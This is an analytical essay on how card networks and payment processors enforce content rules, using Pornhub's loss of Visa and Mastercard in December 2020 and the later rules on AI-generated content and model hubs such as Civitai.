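# Payment companies as enforcers of content rules: Pornhub in 2020 and AI model-sharing sites since 2025

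## How can a payment company set rules for a website's content?

A website that charges money usually takes card payments through a payment processor, one or more banks, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. These companies have rules about what the sites they serve may sell or show. They cannot delete content themselves, but they can end a site's card payments, so a site that depends on subscriptions or sales has a strong reason to change its content before that happens. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the pornography site Pornhub in December 2020, and Civitai, a site where people share AI models that generate images, lost its card payments in 2025. Civitai's files are much harder to control through payments than Pornhub's videos, because anyone can copy the files and use them at home to make new pictures.

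### One card payment from end to end

When someone pays by card on a website, the buyer is the cardholder, the website is the merchant, and the bank that gave the buyer the card is the issuing bank. Three more companies stand between the issuing bank and the merchant. The payment processor, such as Stripe, handles the merchant's payments. The acquirer is the bank that accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf and is responsible to the card network for that merchant. The card network links the acquirer to the issuing bank and writes the rules for both.

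*What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (2010), by MacCarthy, Visa's former head of public policy, describes how such a payment moves through the Visa and Mastercard systems. When the buyer presses "pay", the merchant sends an authorization request to the acquirer, and the network routes it to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the card details and the available funds or credit, then approves or declines the payment. The money moves later, again through the network, from the cardholder's bank to the merchant's account at the acquirer.

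Every company on this route can refuse, but they have very different information. The issuing bank sees a card, an amount and a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business. Gambling merchants carry the code 7995, and a second marker shows that the sale is online, so an American bank can decline every online bet while a British bank approves them. The code doesn't show whether a bet is legal. If a place allows casino games but bans sports betting, both still arrive as 7995. A betting site can also get through by falsely using the code for a T-shirt shop. Network staff looked for such sites by placing test bets by hand, tracing them through the system and contacting the acquirer. They had to continue these checks indefinitely, because merchants would otherwise have gone back to miscoding.

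An acquirer or processor can turn a merchant away at the start or close its account later. The network can order an acquirer to drop a merchant, and Mastercard's rulebook (2026) also lets it terminate a member bank's own participation. But only the merchant knows exactly what a payment bought, because the payment message doesn't identify the picture, video or AI model. The networks have to look at the websites to find out. MacCarthy writes that they are in no better position than anyone else to find sites that sell images of child sexual abuse.

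### How a rule reaches the merchant

Networks do not deal with merchants directly, so they impose content rules through the merchants' banks, known as acquirers. Visa's 2008 rules, which MacCarthy quotes, prohibited acquirers from knowingly accepting illegal transactions and required them to include in each merchant's contract a ban on knowingly submitting such transactions. Mastercard's rules of the same year also covered images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", and gave the sexual exploitation of a minor as one example. Someone at a network or bank has to decide which images fit that description, and can do so without a court ruling.

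The best-documented case of enforcement is Visa's programme against child sexual abuse images, which began in 2002. Visa hired an outside firm to search hundreds of millions of web pages a month for sites that displayed the Visa logo and appeared to sell such images. The firm then made a test purchase, because many of these sites displayed the logo but could not take cards. If the card worked, Visa told the acquirer to stop processing the site's sales immediately, unless the police wanted the site left open for an investigation. Visa fined acquirers that took more than seven days to comply. In August 2006 the firm examined more than eleven million sites a day and found two that accepted Visa cards. It had found nine since the start of that year.

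The arrangement works because the fine falls on the acquirer. An acquirer earns a modest fee from each merchant, so keeping a doubtful one is rarely worth a penalty or a dispute with the network. The same incentive applies when the network acts on an outside complaint, such as one about pirated music. MacCarthy reports that passing the complaint to the acquirer usually settles the matter, because the acquirer either ends the contract or makes the merchant comply. If the acquirer does neither, the network can act against it. Visa also decided to bar cross-border transactions that are illegal in either the merchant's country or the cardholder's.

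The process now involves more paperwork and shorter deadlines. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) include a Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation programme, with an investigation process, duties for the acquirer to respond, and "noncompliance assessments", the network's name for fines. The rules on scams have the clearest deadlines. According to Equifax's *Beyond Compliance*, from 24 July 2026 an acquirer must open an investigation within 72 hours once a merchant meets the criteria for a potential scam, and must cut the merchant off immediately if it confirms the suspicion. The processor Checkout.com says in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program* that it investigates a client after events such as a letter from Mastercard or a private monitoring firm's alert about possibly illegal activity. Those rules deal with fraud, but an objection to content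 can reach a merchant through the same channels.

The payments industry calls some merchants high-risk, largely because their customers dispute more payments. When a buyer disputes a charge, the issuing bank can reverse it, and if the merchant has no money left, the acquirer bears the loss. Mastercard has a registration programme for high-risk merchants, with fees and extra monitoring. It includes online sellers of adult content, gambling sites, and sellers of medicines and tobacco. Adult sites also pay more to accept cards. A federal judge, Alex Kozinski, took an allegation of such higher charges as a sign that card networks were sharing in illegal profits, while MacCarthy attributes them to credit risk. Fewer acquirers want high-risk merchants, so a merchant that loses its acquirer has fewer alternatives.

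When an acquirer ends a merchant's contract for cause, it may also list the merchant in a shared database run by Mastercard, long called MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-Risk Merchants) and now MATCH Pro. Acquirers check the database before they sign a new client. Entries stay for five years, according to the trade magazine The Green Sheet, and are usually removed sooner only if the acquirer added the merchant by mistake or the merchant has fixed a failure in card-data security. Another bank may still accept a listed merchant, but it will see that an earlier one ended the contract.

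Small software companies often add one more layer, a merchant of record such as Paddle, which sells the product to the customer in its own name, deals with sales tax and refunds, and passes on what remains. The card network treats Paddle as the seller. This is convenient because selling abroad can otherwise mean dealing with several acquirers and holding customers' details. But a merchant of record puts many clients' sales through its own accounts, so a client that angers an acquirer endangers the others, and the merchant of record has good reason to be more cautious than the network requires. A site that sells through Paddle must follow the content policies of Paddle, the acquirer and the network, and may find it hard to learn which of the three raised an objection.

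A payment company can impose conditions on a website if the site would struggle to replace its service, which makes that service a payment chokepoint. The book chapter *Revenue Chokepoints*, on websites that sell counterfeit goods, finds payment providers especially powerful because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal hold so much of the market that a site has difficulty replacing them. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2022), in *On the Rise of Payment Firms*, studied three million observations at an online retailer and found that about a quarter of customers gave up the purchase when their preferred way of paying was not readily available. Those were ordinary shoppers who could still use other familiar methods. A site that could not take cards at all would probably lose a larger share of its customers, although people who badly want what it sells may tolerate more inconvenience.

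### What a model hub gives away and what it sells

All of this pressure acts on money, so its effect on a site like Civitai depends on what people there pay for.

An AI image model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer learns from a large collection of pictures. Anyone with a copy of the file and a suitable computer can run the model without an account and without anyone watching. A base model is a general one, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, that others adapt. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, but adapting one takes much less. People usually do this with a LoRA, a small add-on file that lets the base model produce a style, an act or a particular person's likeness.

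LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and the files are small because they store only a compact correction to the base model. One layer of a base model might be a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. Retraining the layer would mean adjusting all of them. A LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds a correction, so that the layer becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a grid of 4,096 by 8 and *A* is a grid of 8 by 4,096. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, less than half of one percent of the original. A hobbyist can train such a file at home from a modest set of photographs and share it as easily as a short video. The file works only with the base model, which is also free to download.

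People find these files on model hubs, websites where users upload, search for and download model weights. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats hubs as a new kind of platform for user-made content and examines Civitai alongside Hugging Face, a much broader hub for AI developers. One of its cases, which involves text rather than images, shows that a hub can both distribute a model and run it for visitors. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher adapted a language model using more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, let it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Visitors could download the file with a click or try the model in a "playground" that ran on Hugging Face's computers. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first suggested keeping the file available with more warnings but switching off the playground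 and the one-click set-up. The staff later blocked access to the model.

A free download involves no payment, so no card network handles it. With on-site generation, the hub runs the model on its own servers and makes the images for the user, usually for a fee. Algorithmia, an older marketplace that Gorwa and Veale describe, made money in a comparable way, by charging a fee each time a customer ran someone else's model through its service. An operator that runs the model itself can refuse or record requests, and can end use of the model on its service by withdrawing it, but a hub has no control over a copy that someone has downloaded.

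Losing card payments therefore directly disrupts on-site generation. It affects the free files only if the hub's owner deletes them, which a processor may require as a condition for handling the paid part of the business. Deciding what to delete is also hard. Gorwa and Veale stress that models are tools as well as content, and that one model can produce harmful material quickly and cheaply, which a single image cannot. The same LoRA of an actress's face can produce a parody film poster or non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Code 7995 similarly covers both legal and illegal bets.

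### What a useful gatekeeper needs

Legal scholars have a framework for deciding when it makes sense to enlist a third party against someone else's wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the idea over to the internet and quotes the four conditions from the original article:

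1. There is serious misconduct that "practicable penalties cannot deter".
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are "missing or inadequate".
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to "detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. The conditions are a test for when the law should compel someone to act. Card networks have often acted without compulsion, but the conditions work just as well for judging whether a payment company is suited to be a gatekeeper.

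People who upload abusive material anonymously are hard to find and often have no money to pay damages, so the condition about penalties is easy to meet. As for the condition about incentives, payment companies have reasons to act even when the law does not hold them liable. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a publisher of adult photographs sued Visa for serving websites that sold stolen copies of its pictures, and the appeals court held that Visa was not liable. The networks went on handling copyright complaints anyway. MacCarthy explains that illegal sales damage the brand, reputable businesses value a partner that answers their complaints, and trust in online shopping is good for card companies. But an incentive to protect a brand need not match the harm to victims. A network could ignore a serious abuse that nobody has noticed and act harshly against lawful material that embarrasses it.

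MacCarthy thinks the system works but sees substantial costs. Networks must pay for screening and monitoring, they block some legal sales along with the illegal ones, and they have to judge complaints on which they have no special expertise. They are good at identifying a type of business but poor at deciding whether it is breaking the law. MacCarthy therefore objects to the proposal by legal scholars Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley to place the duty on whichever party can stop the harm most cheaply. Even the cheapest available enforcement can cost more than the harm it prevents, MacCarthy argues, and a rule that ignores fault puts the burden on people who did nothing wrong. This objection seems right, and it matters more as the rules require finer distinctions. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know a client well enough to supervise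 it. A payment company is naturally suited to being a bouncer, but a rule against AI models of real people requires a chaperone to go through thousands of files and decide whom each one depicts. In practice, the payment company hands that work to the hub by making it a condition of staying connected.

The difficulty is reliable prevention. MacCarthy concludes that payment companies' action has been effective, and for child abuse sites the evidence is the tiny number that still took Visa cards. That count covers only sites still using the card system, so it does not measure how much material had moved elsewhere. Ernie Allen, who led the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, told Congress in 2006 of signs that sellers were steering buyers from credit cards to other ways of paying. Such movement to another site, payment method or tool is called displacement, and it is what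 Kraakman's phrase "market alternatives" warns of.

The judges in *Perfect 10* disagreed on this point. The majority reasoned that Visa could put financial pressure on the offending sites but could not stop anyone from copying or distributing the pictures. Kozinski, dissenting, replied that the pirates' weak link was their "need to get paid". His argument is a good one when the pirate runs a business. Zittrain points out that large-scale copying used to require a business, because presses and distribution cost money, and that the internet let people copy on the same scale through small favours among friends and strangers. People exchanging such favours don't need to get paid. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain says the loss had no practical impact on the distribution and use of file-sharing software.

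A model hub may both sell an image service and host LoRAs that strangers share for free. The paid service has Kozinski's weak link, its reliance on card payments. A card network can stop those sales directly, but it can stop the free copying only indirectly, by frightening the hub's owner into deleting the file. Deletion works only if people who want the model cannot easily get it from a mirror (a copy kept on another site) or from someone who saved it.

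## What happened when Visa and Mastercard left Pornhub?

In December 2020, within two weeks of a newspaper column, Pornhub lost its card payments and took down about four-fifths of its videos. Most people watched for free, and anyone could open an account and upload a video. The site did not check who uploaders were or whether the people on screen had consented. Its owner, MindGeek, now called Aylo, employed moderators, but users uploaded more than 6.8 million videos in 2019. *‘He used Pornhub as the gun’* (Kenner, 2026) describes a woman whose former partner posted videos and photographs of her more than 100 times, through accounts he had opened in her name.

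### From the column to the mass removal

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had met Visa and Mastercard earlier in 2020 and asked them to stop processing payments for Pornhub, the Associated Press reported in *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). On 4 December the *New York Times* published *The Children of Pornhub* (2020), by the columnist Nicholas Kristof. He put the site's traffic at 3.5 billion visits a month, described videos of rape and child abuse on it, and criticised the card companies for helping it to profit.

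Mastercard was investigating Pornhub by 6 December, according to *Mastercard to investigate claims of child abuse on Pornhub* (Marcus, 2020), and Visa opened an investigation too. On 8 December Pornhub stopped unverified users from uploading. Only commercial partners, such as studios, and performers who earned money from their videos through its Model Program could still upload. The site also disabled downloads, except for those that performers in the programme sold.

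Both networks acted on 10 December. Mastercard announced that it had found unlawful content on Pornhub and had told the site's acquirers, "the financial institutions that connect the site to our network", to end card acceptance, as Bloomberg News reported in *Mastercard, Visa halt acceptance of their cards on Pornhub* (2020). Visa suspended acceptance until it finished its own investigation. Its suspension covered all of MindGeek's sites, while Mastercard's decision applied only to Pornhub, according to Gizmodo's *Mastercard, Discover, and Visa Dump Pornhub*. Discover, a smaller American card network, left the next day.

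On Monday 14 December, Pornhub announced that it had removed videos uploaded by unverified users, Christianity Today reported in *Pornhub Removes Majority of Videos in a Victory for Exodus Cry* (2020). Later that month, Visa again allowed payments with its cards on MindGeek sites that show professionally made films. It kept the ban on sites with user uploads, The Express Tribune reported in *Visa continues Pornhub ban*.

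The economists Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric content moderation in search markets*, took the number of videos from archived copies of Pornhub and its two largest rivals:

| Date | Pornhub | XVideos | XNXX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2020 | 13,235,519 | 9,454,872 | 8,603,945 |
| 9 December 2020 | 13,770,758 | 9,751,026 | 8,806,304 |
| 16 December 2020 | 2,901,218 | 9,743,823 | 8,829,659 |
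| 20 June 2021 | 3,284,569 | 9,753,277 | 8,666,671 |

Pornhub removed 10.9 million videos in a week, or 79 percent of its library, leaving about 2.9 million. Thompson, in *What content did Pornhub remove?*, gives a higher figure of 4.7 million left after two days, perhaps because Pornhub was still removing videos.

Nobody knows how much of this material was abusive. Citing a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of Utah later filed, Kenner reports that Aylo removed more than 347,000 videos as non-consensual in all of 2020, about three percent of the number that disappeared in the one December week. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that traces images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 118 cases of such images on Pornhub between 2017 and 2019. Pornhub compared this with 84 million cases on Facebook and argued that critics had singled it out for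 being "an adult content platform", according to Honeysuckle's *Pornhub's New Terms*. The comparison is weak because Facebook reported its own cases, while an outside body found the 118 on Pornhub.

Kristof thought that the great majority of new uploads probably showed consenting adults. Pornhub removed so much because it judged videos by whether it had verified the uploader, which it could check quickly. Reviewing more than ten million videos for consent would have taken far longer, and the videos would have stayed up in the meantime.

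### Did the loss of cards cause the removal?

The upload ban came two days before the card networks left, and may well have been a response to the threat that they would. Both networks had already announced investigations, so MindGeek had good reason to make concessions before they decided. When they left anyway, Pornhub complained that the decision came "just two days after" it had introduced its safeguards, which suggests that it had expected the safeguards to count in its favour. But the column alone might have led to the same ban, since it also embarrassed the company in front of advertisers and politicians.

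The mass removal is better evidence that the card companies' withdrawal influenced MindGeek. On 8 December MindGeek was willing to restrict new uploads but left more than 13 million existing videos in place. By 14 December it had taken most of them down. The largest known change in its circumstances between those dates was the loss of Visa and Mastercard. It could no longer avoid a cut-off, but it could hope to reverse one, especially with Visa, which had left open whether it would return. However, the column was still causing political trouble that week, and MindGeek may have decided for other reasons that it could not defend keeping the old videos.

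Later accusations by the American government fit this reading. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that MindGeek's compliance staff began trying to police abusive videos only in 2020, when card processors threatened "massive fines" and permanent termination. According to the complaint, when a processor threatened a fine over a studio's channel that contained violent material, the company removed the channel from Pornhub and its premium version but left the same videos on other sites. If that is right, the company did only what would satisfy the processor. Aylo settled the case the same month the FTC filed it, so no court tested these claims.

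Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, attributes MindGeek's changes to the newspaper exposé and then to pressure from payment companies, which threatened the firm's business model. This is probably the best account available. Kristof's column made the networks act, and their action explains why MindGeek went so much further in the second week than in the first. It is impossible to say how much each contributed. XVideos and XNXX kept their libraries almost unchanged, but no comparable column had singled them out that month and they had not suffered the same payment cut-off, so comparing them with Pornhub cannot separate the effect of the column from that of the cut-off.

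### Why a free site needed card payments

MindGeek ran free sites funded by advertising and separate sites that charged for access. The FTC alleges that the paid sites had more than 1.3 million subscribers in 2020 and that subscriptions brought in over $350 million that year. Feras Antoon, then chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2021 that advertising made up about half of the company's revenue.

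The split between advertising and subscription revenue is uncertain. *Despite consumer payments bans, credit-card companies still process Pornhub ad buys* (Patriquin, 2022) cites an investor's pitch document that put 2018 revenue at $213 million from advertising and only $52 million from premium subscriptions. The lower subscription figure may leave out many of the paid sites, which would explain most of the gap. By either estimate, a great deal of money depended on cards.

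Visa's suspension at first also covered MindGeek's paid sites, including those that showed only studio films and took no uploads from the public. MindGeek's free videos had therefore put its subscription business at risk. Visa readmitted the studio sites within the month, so MindGeek could realistically hope to regain card payments for part of its business.

Pornhub also sold subscriptions to Pornhub Premium, and performers' videos through a service called ModelHub. After 10 December, visitors could not use Visa or Mastercard to pay for either. Performers might then move to sites that could still sell their work, which could also hurt Pornhub's free site, because their videos attracted the viewers whom advertisers paid to reach.

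According to the FTC, MindGeek's subscription revenue fell to just over $250 million in 2021, and its American subscription revenue fell from over $190 million to just over $100 million. The loss of card payments on Pornhub must account for some of this decline, but the smaller library and the drop in visitors probably reduced subscriptions too. The FTC does not separate these effects.

### Advertising without cards

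Advertisers could still use Visa or Mastercard to buy space on Pornhub through TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising arm, for almost twenty months after the networks left the site. When Patriquin reported this in January 2022, Seth Eisen, a Mastercard senior vice-president, replied that Mastercard's investigation had affected only Pornhub.

Visa and Mastercard suspended TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising business, on 4 August 2022, after a federal court refused on 29 July to release Visa from a lawsuit over abuse videos on MindGeek's sites. In *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity*, Visa's chief executive, Kelly (2022), disagreed with the ruling but wrote that it had created "new uncertainty" about the advertising business. Mastercard (2022) said the ruling had made it aware of advertising revenue "outside of our view" that appeared to fund Pornhub indirectly. That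 explanation is hard to accept, since Eisen's comment in January had appeared in an article about that revenue.

Vice reported in *Visa and Mastercard Cut Ties With Pornhub’s Advertising Network* that a journalist signed up as an advertiser the next morning and found that TrafficJunky still took cryptocurrency, wire transfers and Paxum, a payment service. Most advertisers are businesses, which can easily send a wire transfer, while someone who wants a subscription for one evening is less likely to bother. Advertising should therefore have been harder to stop through the card networks than subscriptions, although there are no good public figures on what the suspension cost.

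Kelly also wrote in August 2022 that nobody could use a Visa card on Pornhub. Neither network appears to have announced a return since. Visa has a reason for caution because it was still a defendant in the same lawsuit in July 2026, according to McGrady (2026), in *Court*. It is unclear how Pornhub collects subscribers' money and pays its performers in 2026. The company has survived, and Kenner reports that Aylo's network of more than 100 sites attracts over 100 million visits a day.

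### Where the viewers went

Madio and colleagues provide the main evidence on traffic. They used daily estimates of visits to 48 adult streaming sites in the United States and seven European countries, and to about 300 news, entertainment and social media sites. They took the change in visits to MindGeek's sites after 10 December and subtracted the change at the non-adult sites over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of events such as holidays and lockdowns, as long as they affected both groups in the same way.

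The researchers measured visits on a logarithmic scale. In one version of the calculation, the estimate for MindGeek is −0.466, which means that visits were 37 percent lower than they would otherwise have been (*e*<sup>−0.466</sup> ≈ 0.63). Another version gives −0.718, a loss of 51 percent. In the later working paper, Madio and colleagues report a fall of 41 percent within one month.

The figures measure the combined effect of everything that happened in those ten days. Some viewers may have left because what Kristof described disgusted them. But people who watched for free did not need a card, so the missing videos are the most likely reason for most of the fall in traffic.

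Thompson's figures also suggest that Pornhub lost a lot of what people came to watch. Thompson had details of 218,000 Pornhub videos from 2008 to 2018, and nearly two years after the December removal ran a script that tried to open each one. 56 percent were gone. Among videos from 2018, the missing ones had a median of 275,216 views, against 110,451 for those still online. These figures don't isolate the effect of the December removal, because some videos disappeared at other times and for other reasons, including copyright complaints.

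Rivals gained visitors slowly, by about 1.3 or 1.4 percent a week in the first version of the study. In the working paper, visits to the big competitors rose by 10 percent over six months, and visits to small "fringe" sites rose by 55 percent. Madio and colleagues describe the fringe sites as often malicious, with mostly pirated videos. Many viewers found them through search engines and through aggregators, which collect links to videos on other sites. MindGeek responded by sending more copyright complaints to remove its rivals' pages from search results.

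The fringe sites' percentage gain was large partly because they started small. In the earlier version, they gained 6 to 7 million visits a day over six months, while the big competitors gained 27 to 43 million. Their combined gain exceeds the 25 to 28 million daily visits that MindGeek lost in the first month, so at least some of the growth must have come from elsewhere. Depending on how the researchers set up the calculation, fringe sites grew either clearly faster than big ones or barely faster. The evidence that MindGeek lost visits is therefore much stronger than the evidence about where its visitors went.

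Visit counts also don't show what people watched. Madio and colleagues reasonably assume that people who moved to other sites were looking for the removed material, but that material included millions of popular and probably consensual videos, along with pirated ones. Someone who went to XVideos in January 2021 may have wanted any of these. The study provides good evidence that viewers in general moved to other sites, but very little evidence about the demand for abusive videos. It also cannot show whether uploaders of abuse moved, although the steady totals at XVideos and XNXX make it unlikely that much of Pornhub's library was transferred to either site.

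A more recent comparison comes from the 25 American states that, from 2023, required adult sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub and some other sites responded by blocking everyone in those states. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) tracked individual people's browsing. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were already on sites that never blocked anyone, and stayed there. Another 30 continued on the blocked sites through VPNs, which make a visitor appear to be somewhere else. About 10 moved to sites without a block, and only 10 disappeared. In 2020 a VPN would not have helped, because the videos were missing from Pornhub everywhere.

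### What performers lost

No good measurement exists of how the withdrawal affected performers' incomes. Pornhub called it "crushing for the hundreds of thousands of models who rely on our platform", but the company wanted card payments restored and gave no earnings figures. Vice reported that sex workers had lost a stable source of income, but described how many only as an "untold number".

Performers could lose money because they could no longer sell videos on Pornhub to customers paying by Visa or Mastercard. Those who received a share of advertising revenue also had a smaller audience. Some lost videos that complied with the rules. One told Thompson's publication, or another outlet that Thompson quotes, that Pornhub repeatedly restored the videos after an email and then disabled them again.

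On the other hand, verified performers no longer competed on Pornhub with millions of anonymous uploads, many of them pirated, and some performers may have moved their business elsewhere. Madio and colleagues note that sites led by individual creators gained market share around the same time, but they do not show that the Pornhub affair caused it. To learn how performers' earnings changed overall, researchers would have to follow the same performers across several sites, before and after December 2020. MindGeek's falling subscription revenue cannot answer the question, because it includes studio sites and does not show how much the company passed on to performers.

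### Why the removal worked on Pornhub, and where it stopped

MindGeek could remove 10.9 million videos so quickly because it held the files. A viewer's browser must request a streamed video from the site's server for each viewing, so once the company disables the video, every link to it on Pornhub stops working. The company did not need to find the uploaders or get their agreement. The video count was still below 3.3 million six months later, so the removal lasted.

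The same control let MindGeek correct some of its mistakes by switching lawful videos back on. Verifying uploaders also made it harder for anonymous users to refill the site. The man Kenner describes could open one account after another in his victim's name because nobody asked him for identification. Even with verification, potentially abusive material still appears on Pornhub, according to Kenner's reading of Aylo's own reports.

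MindGeek had no such control over copies. Until December 2020 visitors could download videos from its free sites, and the FTC alleges that they regularly did so and often uploaded them to other websites, including videos of child abuse and of people who had not consented. Boing Boing (2020) quotes Kristof's warning that a rape video "lives on" in this way even after the authorities have had it removed. Pornhub's ban on downloads did not affect copies people had already saved, and Gizmodo pointed out that it was easy to get round. The removal took the videos off the largest site where strangers could come across them, but nobody has measured how many later reappeared elsewhere.

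## Do the rules written after 2020 fit AI models?

Four months after it left Pornhub, Mastercard announced new rules for every website that sells adult content. A site that takes uploads must know who uploads each item, and the uploader must be able to show who appears in it and that those people consented. These rules fit recorded video well, because the people in it can show identity documents and sign a form. But an AI model file may involve no performer, or a real person who does not know the file exists.

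### What Mastercard and Visa require of adult sites

Verdeschi (2021) announced Mastercard's rules on 14 April in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, explaining that anyone with a smartphone and a Wi-Fi connection could now upload content. The rules took effect on 15 October, according to *Mastercard Standards for Security Rules and Procedures Update* (2021), a notice from the payment processor CCBill to its adult-industry clients.

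Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) contains the detailed text. If a site lets users "upload or generate content", its acquirer must certify that:

- The site has a written agreement with every uploader. The uploader must keep written consent from everyone depicted to appear in the content, to its publication on the site and, if visitors can save a copy, to downloading.
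- The uploader must verify the identity and age of everyone depicted and be able to supply the documents on request.
- The site accepts uploads only from people whose government identity documents it has checked.
- The site reviews all uploaded content before publishing it.

All adult sites, including studios that show only their own films, have further duties. They must resolve complaints within seven business days and remove illegal content immediately. Anyone depicted can appeal to have content removed, and the site must take it down at once if it cannot establish that the person consented. If the person argues that the consent is legally void and the site disagrees, a neutral body must settle the dispute at the site's expense. Sites must also block search terms that suggest child abuse or non-consensual acts, and send the acquirer a monthly list of complaints and flagged content. Mastercard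 can ask for a temporary login to see members-only pages.

The site checks the uploader, who in turn checks the performers and keeps their papers. A man who wants to post videos of a former partner must therefore give his real name and say he has her consent. He can still lie about that, but not anonymously. Much of the system relies on such statements. CCBill, for example, had its clients sign a declaration that they complied.

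The American Civil Liberties Union and a coalition that included sex workers' groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the policy. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that the policy causes sex workers substantial harm with no demonstrable benefit.

Visa later adopted a similar rule for sites with user uploads. Segpay, another processor for adult sites, told clients they should be "in good shape" if they already met Mastercard's rule. Visa (2023) puts online adult content in its highest risk tier, along with gambling, pharmacies, and dating and escort services. An acquirer needs separate approval for each of these categories and must certify every year that its merchants comply. According to Visa's *Combatting illegal activity*, adult sites must hold records showing that every person depicted is an adult who consented, and must resolve complaints within five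 business days.

### OnlyFans and its banks

A site could satisfy the card networks and still have trouble with banks. On 19 August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site where performers sell videos and photographs to fans, announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October but still allow some nudity. The company attributed the change to its banks and the firms that paid its performers.

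Tim Stokely, then chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that banks had forced OnlyFans to adopt the ban. He said that BNY Mellon had rejected transfers connected to the company, and he criticised JPMorgan Chase and Metro Bank. He also said that Mastercard's new rules had played no part in the decision because OnlyFans already complied with them. On 25 August, after performers protested, the company dropped the ban and said that it had secured the assurances it needed.

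Stokely is the main source for the claim about banks, and some press reports suggested that OnlyFans was struggling to attract investors. But his explanation is plausible, because OnlyFans had to send money to its performers as well as collect it from subscribers. A bank that refused to handle the payments to performers could threaten the business even if every card payment went through. Mastercard's standards don't prevent this, since a bank can follow them and still decline a client.

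### What the companies say about AI-generated content

The adult-content section in the February 2025 edition of Mastercard's rules does not mention AI. A reference to live streaming follows the phrase "upload or generate", so Mastercard probably had performers in mind. If the phrase also covers customers who type prompts, an image generator would need a signed agreement and an identity document from each of them. Mastercard has since revised the programme's standards, which may have settled the point. When the trade publication Payments Dive covered a complaint about deepfake pornography in August 2025, a Mastercard spokesperson said that the company had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and that it investigates specific cases it learns of and acts to ensure compliance with local laws and its own rules.

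Visa is more explicit. It prohibits using its cards to buy content depicting non-consensual sexual behaviour or child sexual abuse, and states that these rules "also apply to computer-generated content". Feebeck (2026), in *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*, reports that in late 2025 Visa also began enforcing a rule that sellers of AI-generated adult content must use merchant category code 5967, the code for adult sites. Feebeck writes for LegitScript, which monitors merchants for payment firms.

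Mastercard requires acquirers to register online adult merchants under code 5967. Its *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025) sets out higher charges from mid-2026 for the United States and several other regions. The annual fee for each merchant rises from $500 to $1,000. An acquirer also pays $50,000 a year for a licence to serve high-risk merchants, plus two cents and 0.1 percent on each transaction. The transaction charges on a $20 subscription come to only four cents, but the licence fee gives a bank with one or two small adult clients a good reason to drop them.

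An image generator can attract card networks' attention even if it doesn't advertise adult use. Feebeck (2025), in *Deepfake; Real Risk*, reports that the networks had sent notices about sites that looked harmless. LegitScript flags such sites as an elevated risk because their safeguards are often hard to verify. LegitScript sells monitoring, so it benefits when payment firms worry about this. The difficulty is real, though, because an inspector can look at a gallery but must guess what a generator will produce for the next customer.

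Processors have dealt with the uncertainty in different ways:

- **Stripe** bans many adult services altogether. In January 2024 it extended the list to AI-generated content of the same kinds, as reported in 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Yet it was still handling payments for Civitai and Mage Space, two sites where users made pornographic images.
- **Segpay** accepts adult sites, but Segpay's *User Generated Content* states that "User uploads are prohibited on AI sites". Segpay's *Prohibited Content* applies its bans to cartoons and AI-generated material as well as to real footage.
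- **Creem**, a merchant of record, requires image and video generators to connect to its own moderation tool. Creem's *AI Wrapper Compliance* also bans face-swapping tools and explicit content, and warns that Creem may test what a product generates at any time.

Segpay's ban on uploads means sites don't have to check user-made files, but it also rules out model hubs, which consist largely of such files. Creem's approach suits on-site generation, but not models that people download.

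### A video, an image and a LoRA under the same rules

The main requirements apply to a recorded video, a generated image and a LoRA as follows:

| Requirement | Recorded video | Generated image | LoRA file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the uploader | The site checks a document | Works for a posted image; for on-site generation, the site would have to check customers | The hub checks a document |
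| Verify the age and identity of everyone depicted | Performers show their papers | An invented person has none; a real person took no part | A style has no subject; a likeness has a subject who may know nothing of it |
| Obtain consent | Performers agree to a particular recording | A real person could agree to a particular image | A real person could agree to the file, but not to each image that others will make with it |
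| Review before publication | A moderator watches the video | A moderator or filter checks the image | A moderator sees samples of what the file can produce |
| Resolve complaints | Someone reports the video | Someone reports the image, if it is public | Someone reports the file, but images made with it may be elsewhere |
| Hear an appeal from the person depicted | The site checks consent or removes the video | The site does the same | The hub can remove the file, but not downloaded copies |

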